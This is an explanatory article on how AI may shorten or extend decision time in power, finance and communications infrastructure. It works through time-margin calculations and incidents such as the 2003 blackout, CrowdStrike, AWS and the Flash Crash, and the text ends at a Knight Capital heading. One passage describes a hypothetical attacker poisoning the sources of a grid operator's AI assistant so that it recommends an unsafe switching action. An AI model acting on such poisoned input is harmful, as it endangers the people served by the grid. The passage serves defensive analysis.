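# How rapid AI progress shortens decision time and spreads failures across power, finance and communications

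## What decision time is and how infrastructures depend on each other

Decision time is the time between the first sign of trouble in a technical system and the point after which people can no longer prevent serious harm. It matters most in critical infrastructure, meaning electricity, payments, telephone networks and other systems whose failure would seriously harm a society. Within the decision time, operators have to notice a fault, find its cause, agree on a response and carry it out. Infrastructures also rely on each other. A telephone exchange needs electricity, a power company needs telephones and data links to direct its crews, and banks need both. If operators don't respond to a fault in one system quickly enough, it can therefore stop services in the others.

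Artificial intelligence (AI) can shorten decision time by making harm arrive sooner, for instance by speeding up an attack, but it can also give operators more time by helping them find and repair a fault more quickly.

### The time margin

The time margin is the time available before harm becomes unstoppable, minus the time that people need to respond:

Margin = time available − (detection + diagnosis + authorisation + action)

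Suppose a pump fails at a waterworks, and the rising water will damage the motors beyond repair in 20 minutes. The operators need 5 minutes to notice the fault, 10 to find its cause, 10 to get permission to shut the plant down and 5 to do it. The response takes 30 minutes, so the margin is 20 − 30 = −10 minutes, and the shutdown comes 10 minutes too late even though nobody made a mistake. A better alarm would not save the motors, because the steps after detection take 25 minutes.

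The closest official precedent for this way of counting is IDHEAS-ECA, a U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) method for estimating how likely people are to fail at a task during an accident. It divides the human response into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. Analysts draw up a timeline of the event and estimate the time available and the time required, but they treat both as uncertain and calculate a probability instead of a single difference between them.

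That probability, P_t, is the chance that the task takes longer than the time left NRC researchers describe as "available before undesired consequences occur". A separate probability, P_c, covers errors of the mind, such as a missed alarm or a misread gauge. The method combines them:

Probability of failure = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

Operators can run out of time even when the average margin looks comfortable, because the times involved vary. Suppose the motors at the waterworks last 35 minutes on average and the response still takes 30, leaving an average margin of 5 minutes. If the two times vary independently along bell curves with standard deviations of 6 and 8 minutes, the margin has a standard deviation of 10 minutes (the square root of 6² + 8²), and the operators run out of time in about 31 per cent of cases. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of a mental error, the probability of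 failure is 1 − 0.95 × 0.69, or about 34 per cent.

Adding up four steps is a simplification. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual study of far more extreme outcomes, uses nearly the same sequence and notes that its steps may overlap. An automatic limit or a precautionary shutdown can also take effect after a warning, before anyone understands the problem. The first response then doesn't include diagnosis, although the operators will need it before they restart the plant.

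### Clocks from microseconds to years

The time people have to make a decision, and the time they need, vary widely between infrastructures. On an electricity grid, protective relays detect a short circuit and open the breakers around it without human help. People make their decisions long before the fault, when they choose the relays' settings. *Incident Review*, published by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes a disturbance on 10 July 2024 in which a 230-kilovolt line suffered six faults within 82 seconds. The protection system cleared each fault in 42 to 66 milliseconds.

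Human operators handle the problems that remain after the relays have acted. When a large group of data centres in Virginia suddenly disconnected from the grid on 22 July 2026, the regional grid operator PJM cut generation and brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limit in nine minutes. The standard allows 30 minutes. The 21 minutes to spare are only a rough measure of the time margin, because irreversible harm may come before or after the regulatory deadline.

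Electronic traders compete over millionths of a second, while the rules that pause trading deliberately work over seconds and minutes. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) examined stock exchange messages. These include failed attempts to trade or cancel an order, so they show who lost a race between traders as well as who won. In the shares of the FTSE 100, an index of large companies listed in London, races occurred about once a minute per share, and their most common duration was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for American investors, explains that trading in a share pauses for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a permitted band and stays there for 15 seconds.

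Internet routers exchange announcements of the addresses they can reach. When a cable breaks or an engineer enters a wrong setting, the change usually spreads from network to network within seconds to minutes. Organisations usually take days to months to install a patch, a software change that repairs a flaw.

Rules take the longest to put in place. Data centres in the same part of Virginia had already dropped about 1,500 megawatts of demand at once in July 2024, and they did so again in February 2025. The federal energy regulator did not order NERC to write the first enforceable standards for such users until July 2026. PJM expects requirements for ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance, to follow in 2027.

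| Process | Typical clock | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic trading, machine against machine | Microseconds | Most common race: 5 to 10 millionths of a second | Aquilina and colleagues |
| Grid protection | Fractions of a second | Faults cleared in 42 to 66 milliseconds | NERC |
| Electronic trading, automatic pause | Seconds to minutes | 15 seconds at the price limit, then a five-minute pause | *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* |
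| Internet routing | Seconds to minutes | New routes spread after a cable breaks | Rough range |
| Grid operators | Minutes | Balance restored in 9 minutes; the standard allows 30 | PJM |
| Patching | Days to months | An operator tests and installs a repair | Rough range |
| Rule-making | Years | Disturbance in July 2024, ride-through rules expected in 2027 | PJM |

Problems arise when only a slow process can correct a fast one. A trader cannot intervene in a trading race that lasts ten microseconds, and a regulator cannot write a rule during a grid disturbance. People can influence such events only beforehand, through settings, limits and spare capacity.

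### Why repairs to infrastructure take so long

Patching is slow partly because some software controls physical equipment. Computers that do this are called operational technology (OT), and include the controller that opens a valve at a waterworks and the relay that trips a breaker in a substation. Information technology (IT) means office computers and the systems behind them, such as e-mail, accounts and customer records. Restarting an office server after an update keeps staff waiting a few minutes, but restarting the valve controller may stop the flow of water.

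In the review *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at Australia's science agency, CSIRO, list constraints on infrastructure operators, including the need to run continuously, limited time for testing, and the need to connect old operational technology (OT) to newer IT. They argue that many security researchers make assumptions that do not fit these conditions, such as transparent models and controlled test environments.

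A vulnerability is a flaw in software or equipment that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. If the waterworks' controller accepts commands without a password, that is a vulnerability. A program that sends the controller a false command to close the valve is an exploit. The manufacturer's patch is a new version that requires a password, but it protects the plant only after the plant's engineers install it.

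The time margin here is the time until an attacker has a working exploit minus the time needed to patch, which includes finding every affected controller, testing the patch and interrupting service to install it. If an attacker needs three days and the waterworks needs fourteen, the margin is minus eleven days. The engineers could skip the tests to save time, but a bad patch can stop a controller even without an attack.

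### Common-mode failure, propagation and tight coupling

A faulty software update can stop many organisations at once. Suppose two banks that never deal with each other use the same security program. Its maker sends out a faulty update, and the cash machines of both banks stop, though neither bank caused the other's failure. This is a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a weakness, supplier or trigger.

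Propagation means that one system fails because another it depends on has failed. For example, if a power cut outlasts the batteries at a mobile-phone mast, nearby phones lose their signal. In a cascade, each failure also puts more load or stress on what is left, as when one power line disconnects and its current overloads the next.

The two mechanisms call for different protection. The batteries at the mast give the phone company a few hours to bring a generator. The banks have no such interval with the shared update, and a backup system that runs the same program will fail along with the main one. Both mechanisms can occur in one incident, but Sienicki and Sienicki caution that simultaneous failures do not by themselves prove a cascade. They also cite mathematical models, published by Buldyrev and colleagues in 2010, in which networks that depend on each other were more vulnerable than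 the same networks on their own. Whether a real power grid and telephone network behave that way depends on their connections and safeguards.

How quickly a failure spreads depends on what the sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, calls coupling. In a tightly coupled system the work cannot wait, its steps follow a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. The only buffers or substitutes are those its designers built in. *Normal Accidents*, an entry on the American patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet, emphasizes that a process, once begun, must finish within a certain period. A university is loosely coupled, because another lecturer can stand in for an absent one and the dean can delay or reverse a mistaken decision.

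Perrow treats complexity as separate from tight coupling. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so its operators can understand a failure even when they cannot stop it. What he calls "normal" accidents, which are rare but inescapable, happen in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex, where small failures interact in ways no designer foresaw. His main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where four failures coincided. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. The instrument readings were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Only the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident saved the rest of the core.

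Tight coupling shrinks the time margin by reducing the time available, and complexity shrinks it by lengthening diagnosis. Together they also make authorisation harder. Perrow argues that tight coupling calls for central decisions, because events move fast and only the top has a complete view. Complexity calls for local decisions, because only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of small, unexpected faults. He found no clear solution short of massive redesign. His chart of systems classes power grids as tightly coupled, and he says his theory also applies to banking and finance.

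Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept much of this diagnosis but find Perrow too pessimistic. They say he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which they agree can backfire. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. But engineers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control loosens coupling by keeping aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct a mistake before it endangers anyone. Engineers can also prepare for accidents without foreseeing each one, as they do by putting lifeboats on ships. The objection is persuasive for systems under a single designer, but it is harder to apply to a banking or telephone network that many companies built separately, because no one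 has the authority to loosen the coupling across the whole network.

### Three routes by which AI changes the margin

AI can change both the time available and the time needed through growing capability, wider access and integration into operations. The general argument for these mechanisms is still conceptual. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no calibrated measurements, and Thapa and colleagues base their five-part framework, which runs from new capabilities to the capacity to respond, on a qualitative synthesis of earlier work.

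More capable AI shortens the margin when it speeds up the cause of the harm. Thapa and colleagues expect AI to help attackers carry out reconnaissance, adapt exploits and coordinate attacks in several stages, which would leave defenders less time. If an attacker with better tools could ruin the motors at the waterworks in 12 minutes instead of 20, the margin would fall from minus 10 minutes to minus 18. AI can also help defenders find flaws first, spot unusual behaviour and write fixes. If an AI system cut diagnosis from 10 minutes to 2, the margin in the original case would improve to minus 2. With both changes, it would be minus 10 again.

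Even instant detection and diagnosis could not prevent harm that occurs within 15 minutes at the waterworks, because permission and shutdown together take that long. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar mismatch over longer periods, when developers deploy consequential changes to AI systems faster than institutions can assess and respond to them. They add that this need not end badly, because existing restrictions may already cover a change, or the developer can hold it back until the safeguards are ready.

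Wider access to AI can shorten the margin without any advance in the best systems. It lets less skilled people use technical tools, sometimes through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. More attackers mean more simultaneous incidents, which the defenders' specialists may have to handle one at a time. If the waterworks' only crew spends 30 minutes on one fault, a second fault that began at the same moment will have done its damage before they reach it. Wider access also helps defenders. A small utility that could never hire a night shift of security analysts might get a quick first diagnosis from an AI system. However, fluent answers from an AI system do not show that the user can carry out the task. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that anyone who claims AI helps attackers or defenders must compare people using it with similar people using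 conventional tools.

When AI is integrated into operations, it becomes part of how operators respond to failures. It can monitor thousands of sensors and warn of a failing pump before the water rises, which gives them more time to act. It can also suggest a cause and prepare the repair. But an automated system that takes a wrong action may spread the damage before anyone understands it, and when many operators rely on one model, they share its weaknesses. Dependence on AI can also make authorisation take longer, because managers hesitate to switch off a system they cannot do without.

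Thapa and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired engineer under time pressure accepts it. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Under the NRC's formula, it can make failure more likely even when the crew responds faster. Suppose AI advice reduces the chance of running out of time at the waterworks from 31 to 10 per cent but raises the chance of a mental error from 5 to 30 per cent. The probability of failure then rises from about 34 to 37 per cent.

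One remedy that Thapa and colleagues describe is to limit the AI system with narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, a way to undo its actions and human approval at set points. Every approval adds minutes, so operators have to decide beforehand which actions are safe to automate. At the waterworks, an AI system might be allowed to close a valve that someone can reopen a minute later, but need the manager's approval to shut down the whole plant.

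## 2003 to 2025: Failures that crossed between electricity, telephones and shared software

Between 2003 and 2025, failures in power grids, telephone networks and shared software repeatedly disrupted whole regions or several sectors at once, with no known contribution from modern AI. Investigators and the companies involved blamed overgrown trees, configuration errors and faults in conventional software. These failures provide a baseline for judging later outages, including those of November 2026, whose cause is disputed. Because large outages also happened without AI, its presence in a failed system does not show that it caused the failure.

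### The Northeast blackout of 14 August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 struck parts of eight American states and the Canadian province of Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Power was out for four days in some parts of the United States. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) places the start of the failure in northern Ohio, on the grid of the utility FirstEnergy.

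Grid operators cannot watch thousands of measurements at once, so they depend on computer alarms to alert them when a line disconnects or a voltage falls too low. At 14:14 FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up until its buffer overflowed. FirstEnergy had no warning for a failure of the alarm program itself, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing had changed. Other programs still collected correct measurements, but the operators had no reason to search through them screen by screen.

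When the company's main computer failed at 14:41, the system automatically moved all its programs, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup computer, which failed 13 minutes later. Automatic messages alerted the IT staff, who restarted the main computer by 15:08 and saw that its programs were running. The alarms were still frozen, but the IT staff did not ask the operators whether they were working.

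| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Voltages have begun to fall | The alarms stop and the operators do not notice |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | No alarm; a neighbouring utility telephones five minutes later, but the operators see nothing wrong |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and stays disconnected | No alarm |
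| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and stays disconnected | No alarm |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton disconnects for good | No alarm |
| 15:42 | Smaller lines are failing | An operator tells the IT staff that the computers are not updating |
| 15:56 | The Sammis–Star line appears overloaded | PJM telephones a warning; the operators think the main trouble lies on another grid |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star disconnects | The failure begins to spread beyond northeastern Ohio |

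The three lines that failed between 15:05 and 15:41 were carrying 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their emergency ratings. They failed because trees had grown into the space beneath them. All three shared this weakness, so this was partly a common-mode failure. It was also a cascade, because each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines, which heated them and made them sag closer to the trees.

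People outside the control room noticed the trouble first. The neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), called repeatedly about the line it shared with FirstEnergy, and an operator at the Perry nuclear plant called three times about swings in voltage. FirstEnergy's operators trusted their own screens over these reports. At 15:56 one of them concluded that "AEP must have lost some major stuff". The mistake resembles automation bias, except that the operators were relying on the absence of alarms rather than on automated advice.

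The Sammis–Star line failed 60 minutes after Harding–Chamberlin. Under the rules, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes after the first failure to return the grid to a state in which it could survive the loss of any one further line or power station. Its operators took about 37 minutes to recognise that their computers were not working properly, and 14 minutes later they still had not found the cause. That left about ten minutes to authorise and take action before Sammis–Star failed.

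Investigators simulated cutting off 500 and then 1,000 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41, and found that such a cut would have kept Sammis–Star in service. Even the larger cut is less than 2 per cent of the 61,800 megawatts that the blackout interrupted. However, FirstEnergy had few switches for cutting off customers remotely. AEP had meanwhile asked PJM to reduce electricity trades across the region by 350 megawatts, which usually takes 30 to 60 minutes. The line AEP wanted to relieve disconnected within ten minutes, and the task force calculated that the reduction would have done little for it anyway.

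After 15:42, the IT staff and operators discussed fully restarting the control system to repair the alarms, but decided against it. They did not know how long the restart would take, and during it they would have had even less control over a grid they now considered precarious.

After the Sammis–Star line failed, people could do almost nothing to stop the spread, and according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a technical report by NERC, the equipment then installed could have stopped it only with difficulty, if at all. IEEE Spectrum's *Darkness Falls* puts the start of the fastest phase at 16:10:38. Within six seconds the Pennsylvania system had disconnected from its neighbours, New England separated before the minute was out, and by 16:13 the cascade was essentially complete. The control room's chance to act had therefore come in the preceding two hours. The NERC report does not call the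 failed alarm program or the trees the causes of the blackout, and notes that earlier blackouts had exposed poor tree-trimming, inadequate operator training and a lack of tools for seeing the state of the grid.

### A model of two networks that need each other

About six weeks later, on 28 September 2003, a blackout in Italy prompted a mathematical model of what happens when a power grid and a communications network depend on each other. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), a draft of the paper they published in 2010, sets out the model.

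The model has two networks with the same number of nodes. The nodes in the first might be power stations, and those in the second might be the computers that control them. Each power station depends on one particular computer for instructions, and that computer depends on the same station for electricity. Within each network, links join the nodes at random, with an average of k links per node.

The failure begins when a random share of the power stations stops working, along with the computers paired with them. Any other station or computer also stops if it loses its connection to the main cluster of its own network, and its partner in the other network then stops too. This can cut off more of that network, stopping further partners in turn. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a later paper on the model, gives an example in which losing one power station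 blacks out more than half the system.

When the process ends, the share P of nodes still working satisfies

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

A node escapes the initial failure with probability p. It then needs at least one link to the surviving cluster in its own network. With random links, it has kP such links on average, so it has none with probability e^(−kP) and at least one with probability 1 − e^(−kP). Its partner needs the same kind of link in the other network. The two networks have separate random links, so the probabilities multiply and the bracket is squared. A single network that depends on nothing else follows the same equation without the square.

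For one network, the surviving cluster shrinks gradually and disappears when p falls to 1/k. For two, it disappears suddenly when p falls just below 2.4554/k. With four links per node, those thresholds are 0.25 and 0.61. Solving the equations for k = 4 gives the following results:

| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working, one network | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
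| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

When the initial damage is small, the second network makes little difference. But when the damage rises from 38 to 39 per cent, the working share of the two dependent networks falls from 37 per cent to zero, while the single network barely changes. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) identifies this abrupt collapse as the main difference from an isolated network.

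The failure can also slow down before it destroys the whole network. After an initial loss of 39 per cent of the nodes, the first five rounds of failures leave about 54, 45, 41, 39 and 37 per cent working, and the failures continue until none are left. Buldyrev and colleagues show that the number of rounds rises steeply as the damage approaches the threshold. In a real system, many slow rounds would give operators time to intervene, but the model does not specify how long a round lasts.

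The model also reverses a common rule of network design. A single network usually withstands random failures better if it has a few hubs with many links, because a random failure is unlikely to hit them. When two networks depend on each other, a hub in one may depend on a node in the other that has only one or two links, and the hub stops working as soon as that node loses its connection.

### Why real grids may behave differently

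Power engineers have objected that real failures do not spread this way. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, point out that when a power line fails, its current moves to every parallel path, so the next overload may occur hundreds of miles away. A power station that loses communications continues to run, but the control centre can no longer observe or adjust it. Most control equipment also has batteries and sends its messages over private networks instead of the public internet.

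They also interpret the Italian blackout differently. Communication failures reportedly made the blackout last longer by hindering the work of restoring power, whereas the simpler models imply that such failures made it spread over a larger area.

To test the effect of coupling, the researchers simulated a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and a communications network alongside it. They removed some nodes at random, then repeatedly recalculated the flow of power and disconnected the most overloaded element until the overloads ended or 30 simulated minutes had passed. Wherever the control centre still had a connection, it could measure the overloads and reduce supply or demand to relieve them. The researchers mainly measured the probability that at least half the original demand was still being supplied at the end.

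The study compared three forms of dependence between the power grid and its communications network. In the "vulnerable" version, a communications node's failure immediately caused its power node to fail, and more coupling made the grid weaker. In the "ideal" version, batteries kept communications running through any power failure, and more coupling made the grid stronger. In the "intermediate" version, a communications node's chance of failing rose with the severity of the local power cut, reaching 50% where half the demand had been lost, and more coupling still made the grid stronger. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the study, attributes the benefit to the control centre's ability to relieve overloaded equipment before it fails.

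*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) uses a third kind of model, in which two connected power grids can absorb each other's excess load. Adding some connections reduced one grid's chance of a large cascade by 70 per cent, but beyond a certain point further connections made large cascades more likely again.

The objection is a strong reason not to read the threshold of 0.61 as a forecast for a real grid. But Korkali and colleagues' simulations assume that the control centre uses its information well and chooses the best available action. In Ohio, measurements still reached FirstEnergy's computers and its operators could still have sent commands, but they got little benefit from either because they did not know what was happening.

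### Rogers, July 2022

A telephone company can create a similar dependence inside its own network. Rogers, one of Canada's largest, carried its mobile and fixed-line traffic through the same central routers, according to iPhone in Canada's *CRTC Report Explains the ‘Catastrophic’ Rogers Outage from 2022* (2024). In July 2022, during an upgrade to this shared core, a configuration error flooded the routers with data and crashed them, the Canadian business outlet BIV reported. Configuring the routers differently could have prevented the failure.

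Rogers's service failed at 4:58 a.m. on 8 July and returned gradually until 7:00 a.m. the next day, 26 hours later. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which the Canadian telecommunications regulator commissioned, counts more than 12 million customers who lost service. These customers included institutions that provide critical services such as electronic payments and Interac e-Transfer, which sends money between bank accounts. CBC (2024) reports that people and businesses also lost access to 911.

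Inside Rogers this was a common-mode failure, because mobile phones and home connections depended on the same routers. The two normally back each other up, but a household that bought both from Rogers lost both. The banks' own accounts and computers were working, but the failure spread to payments because the payment services relied on Rogers for their data links.

Separate cores for mobile and fixed-line traffic would remove the shared weakness, but building them takes far longer than correcting a faulty setting. When the regulator published the findings in July 2024, two years after the outage, MobileSyrup (2024) reported that Rogers had not finished separating the cores. The regulator was nevertheless satisfied that the company had dealt with the cause of the outage.

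### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Customers of the security company CrowdStrike all ran the same program, although they did not depend on one another or share a telephone network. The program, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an attack and receives frequent updates that describe new methods of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty update for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The update was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques.

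CrowdStrike's update exposed a mismatch that earlier checks had missed. The Hacker News (2024) explains that a template had 21 inputs but the program on the customer's computer had fewer values, so it tried to read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company released the update based on tests from March.

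CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed more than eight million devices, an average of about 100,000 a minute. Airlines, banks and healthcare services were among those affected, according to Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*. This was almost purely a common-mode failure, although it also propagated to some people who relied on these services, such as stranded passengers.

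Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet loaded it but did not fix those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of the program's Windows installations were online again on 29 July, ten days after a fault that lasted little more than an hour.

### Staged rollout and what it costs in time

The clearest lesson of the CrowdStrike failure is staged rollout, sending a change to a few machines first and to the rest only if those keep working. Suppose a supplier has eight million machines to update. It updates 1 per cent of them, waits four hours, brings the total to 10 per cent, waits another 12 hours and then updates the rest. An update that crashes every machine it reaches would stop 80,000 machines instead of eight million, provided the supplier notices the crashes within four hours.

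That condition is harder to meet than it seems. A crashed computer may be unable to report its failure, so the supplier has to treat silence as a warning. FirstEnergy's operators did not do this in 2003. The first machines must also resemble the rest. If they are all new office computers, the test gives little evidence of how an old machine at an airport check-in desk will behave. A fault that appears only after several days, or only under heavy load, will go undetected in the early stages.

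Staged rollout also delays protection. In the example, 90 per cent of customers wait 16 hours for an update that may be intended to stop an attack already under way. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how likely a bad update is and how fast the attackers work. If one update in 2,000 crashes every machine that receives it, releasing updates to everyone at once crashes an average of 4,000 machines per update, while staged rollout crashes an average of 40. The average wait across all customers is just under 15 hours. If losing a machine to attackers is as bad as having it crash, staging is better unless attackers are breaking into more than about 270 unprotected machines an hour.

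No single schedule suits every change, because the break-even point varies. A supplier can take days to roll out a new feature, since customers lose little by waiting. For an urgent security patch, it may have to shorten the stages to an hour or less, which still limits the spread of a fault that causes immediate crashes. If attackers become faster, each hour of waiting becomes more dangerous, but skipping the stages would bring back the risk that CrowdStrike's customers faced in July 2024.

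### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Some automated changes happen continuously, with no distinct release that engineers can roll out in stages. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, two automated processes in its Northern Virginia region interfered with each other and cut off access to DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on.

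The fault was in the system that maintains DynamoDB's entries in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which matches names to numerical addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly creates a new list of addresses. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the lists independently, so the work can continue if one copy fails.

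That night one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry, a second Enactor had already installed a much newer list. The slow Enactor overwrote the new list with the old one. The second Enactor then ran its routine clean-up and deleted the old list as out of date, although it was now the list in use. This left DynamoDB's main entry with no addresses, and the inconsistent state prevented the Enactors from installing another list. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which process finishes first.

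The database became unreachable at 23:48 Pacific time. AWS engineers identified the DNS problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 02:25, but secondary failures prolonged the wider disruption until 14:20, more than 14 hours after it began.

The first of these involved the system that manages the physical servers on which AWS starts virtual computers for customers. It holds a lease on each server, which it must renew every few minutes using DynamoDB. While the database was unreachable, the leases slowly expired. When the database returned, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that the new ones expired before it could finish, and each failed attempt added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 04:14 its engineers began to limit incoming work and restart selected machines, and by 05:28 they had restored the leases.

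New virtual computers could start again, but a backlog of network settings left many without a working connection. Automatic health checks, which test whether equipment can receive traffic, then detected some of these faulty connections and removed healthy equipment from service. The equipment returned when it passed the next check, but was later removed again. AWS detected the problem at 06:52 and switched off the automatic removals at 09:36, which ended the connection errors.

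Within AWS, the failure spread from service to service, and in places the retries and removals turned it into a cascade. For the companies that rented these services, it was a common-mode failure through a shared supplier. Heise's *AWS Outage* lists the messaging service Signal, Amazon's video streaming and Amazon Music among the affected services. Some people who phoned businesses that ran their call centres on Amazon Connect heard busy tones or silence, and some call-centre staff could not sign in.

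Spreading data across regions helped some customers but not all. Those who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use the copies, although these fell out of date. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but a separate account-checking system then returned invalid answers. This locked out legitimate customers, who could not open or update support cases for almost three hours.

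AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide and said it would fix the race condition before turning it back on. It also planned to limit how much capacity the health checks can remove when they shift traffic away from a group of data centres. Like a staged rollout, this limit gives engineers time to notice an automatic mistake while it is still small, but it will also slow the removal of equipment that really has failed.

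## 2010 to 2016: Markets that moved faster than people, and the automatic halts that followed

Trading programs disrupted the American stock market in 2010 and again in 2012, each time within an hour. These programs followed fixed rules and were far simpler than modern AI models. Regulators and exchanges responded with new circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when prices move too far too fast, to give people time to catch up. China introduced its own version in January 2016 and withdrew it after four trading days.

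### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices, already down more than 4 per cent, fell another 5 to 6 per cent in minutes and recovered almost as fast. This account comes from *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chair, told the Senate that investors had been nervous all day about Greece's finances and the British elections.

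The trouble began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. At 14:32 Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of them, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

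Heavy trading does not always mean many willing buyers. If 30,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 2,700 in the next. If traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume doubled, it would try to sell 5,400, even though nobody new wanted to keep them.

At first there were enough buyers. Some were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second and seldom hold a position for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and simultaneously sold shares in the companies in the index, which spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

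By 14:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The Dow Jones index was down 3.9 per cent at 14:42 and lost another 573 points in the next five minutes. Liquidity, the supply of standing offers to trade, was vanishing. At 14:45:28 the E-mini market had offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The fund's program alone, selling at its average pace until then, would have used them up in about 23 seconds.

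At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Stop orders are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The safeguard paused trading if a chain of these orders would have moved the price by more than 6 index points, roughly half a per cent. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new opening price. When trading resumed at 14:45:33, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

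Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had turned. Between 14:40 and 15:00, traders and ordinary investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those at 14:40. Most prices were back to normal by 15:08, and the exchanges later cancelled these trades.

The timing suggests that the pause helped, although a single event cannot show whether the fall would have stopped anyway. Five seconds is too short for a fund manager to work out what is happening, but long enough for trading firms' computers to send new orders. Nobody had to diagnose the problem or authorise the pause, because the exchange had set the rule in advance.

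### What the high-frequency traders did

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested this in *The Flash Crash*, using account-level records of E-mini trades for 6 May and the three days before. They used the earlier days to identify 16 high-frequency traders, the most active of the accounts that bought and sold constantly while keeping their holdings small. These traders accounted for about 34 per cent of trading volume on the earlier days and 29 per cent on 6 May.

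The researchers then compared second-by-second changes in these accounts' holdings with changes in price. The relationship did not change significantly while prices fell, but it did for a larger group of slower intermediaries, which the study calls market makers. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the selling. During the fall, investors reducing their holdings sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors increasing theirs bought. Arbitrageurs and other short-term traders bought most of the excess.

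Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, nearly twice the number of offers to buy left at 14:45:28. Prices dropped sharply. The slower market makers kept their contracts until after the pause.

It is harder to establish whether this made the crash worse, and the researchers' wording changed over the years. In a 2011 draft of *The Flash Crash*, they concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses worsened the volatility. In a 2014 draft, they wrote that these traders contributed to the crash by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others. The more cautious published version reports that the traders' behaviour stayed the same, and avoids claims about cause because prices and holdings affect each other.

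These findings are compatible, because a habit that does little harm on an ordinary day can be dangerous when buyers are scarce. High-frequency traders were usually quick to take the last good offers to buy. On the three days before the crash, they made about 34 per cent of the sales that used up standing offers at the best price, but 55 per cent of the last 100 contracts sold before that price dropped. There is strong evidence that they did not start the crash, but the case that they amplified it rests mainly on the timing of those 2,000 sales.

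### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

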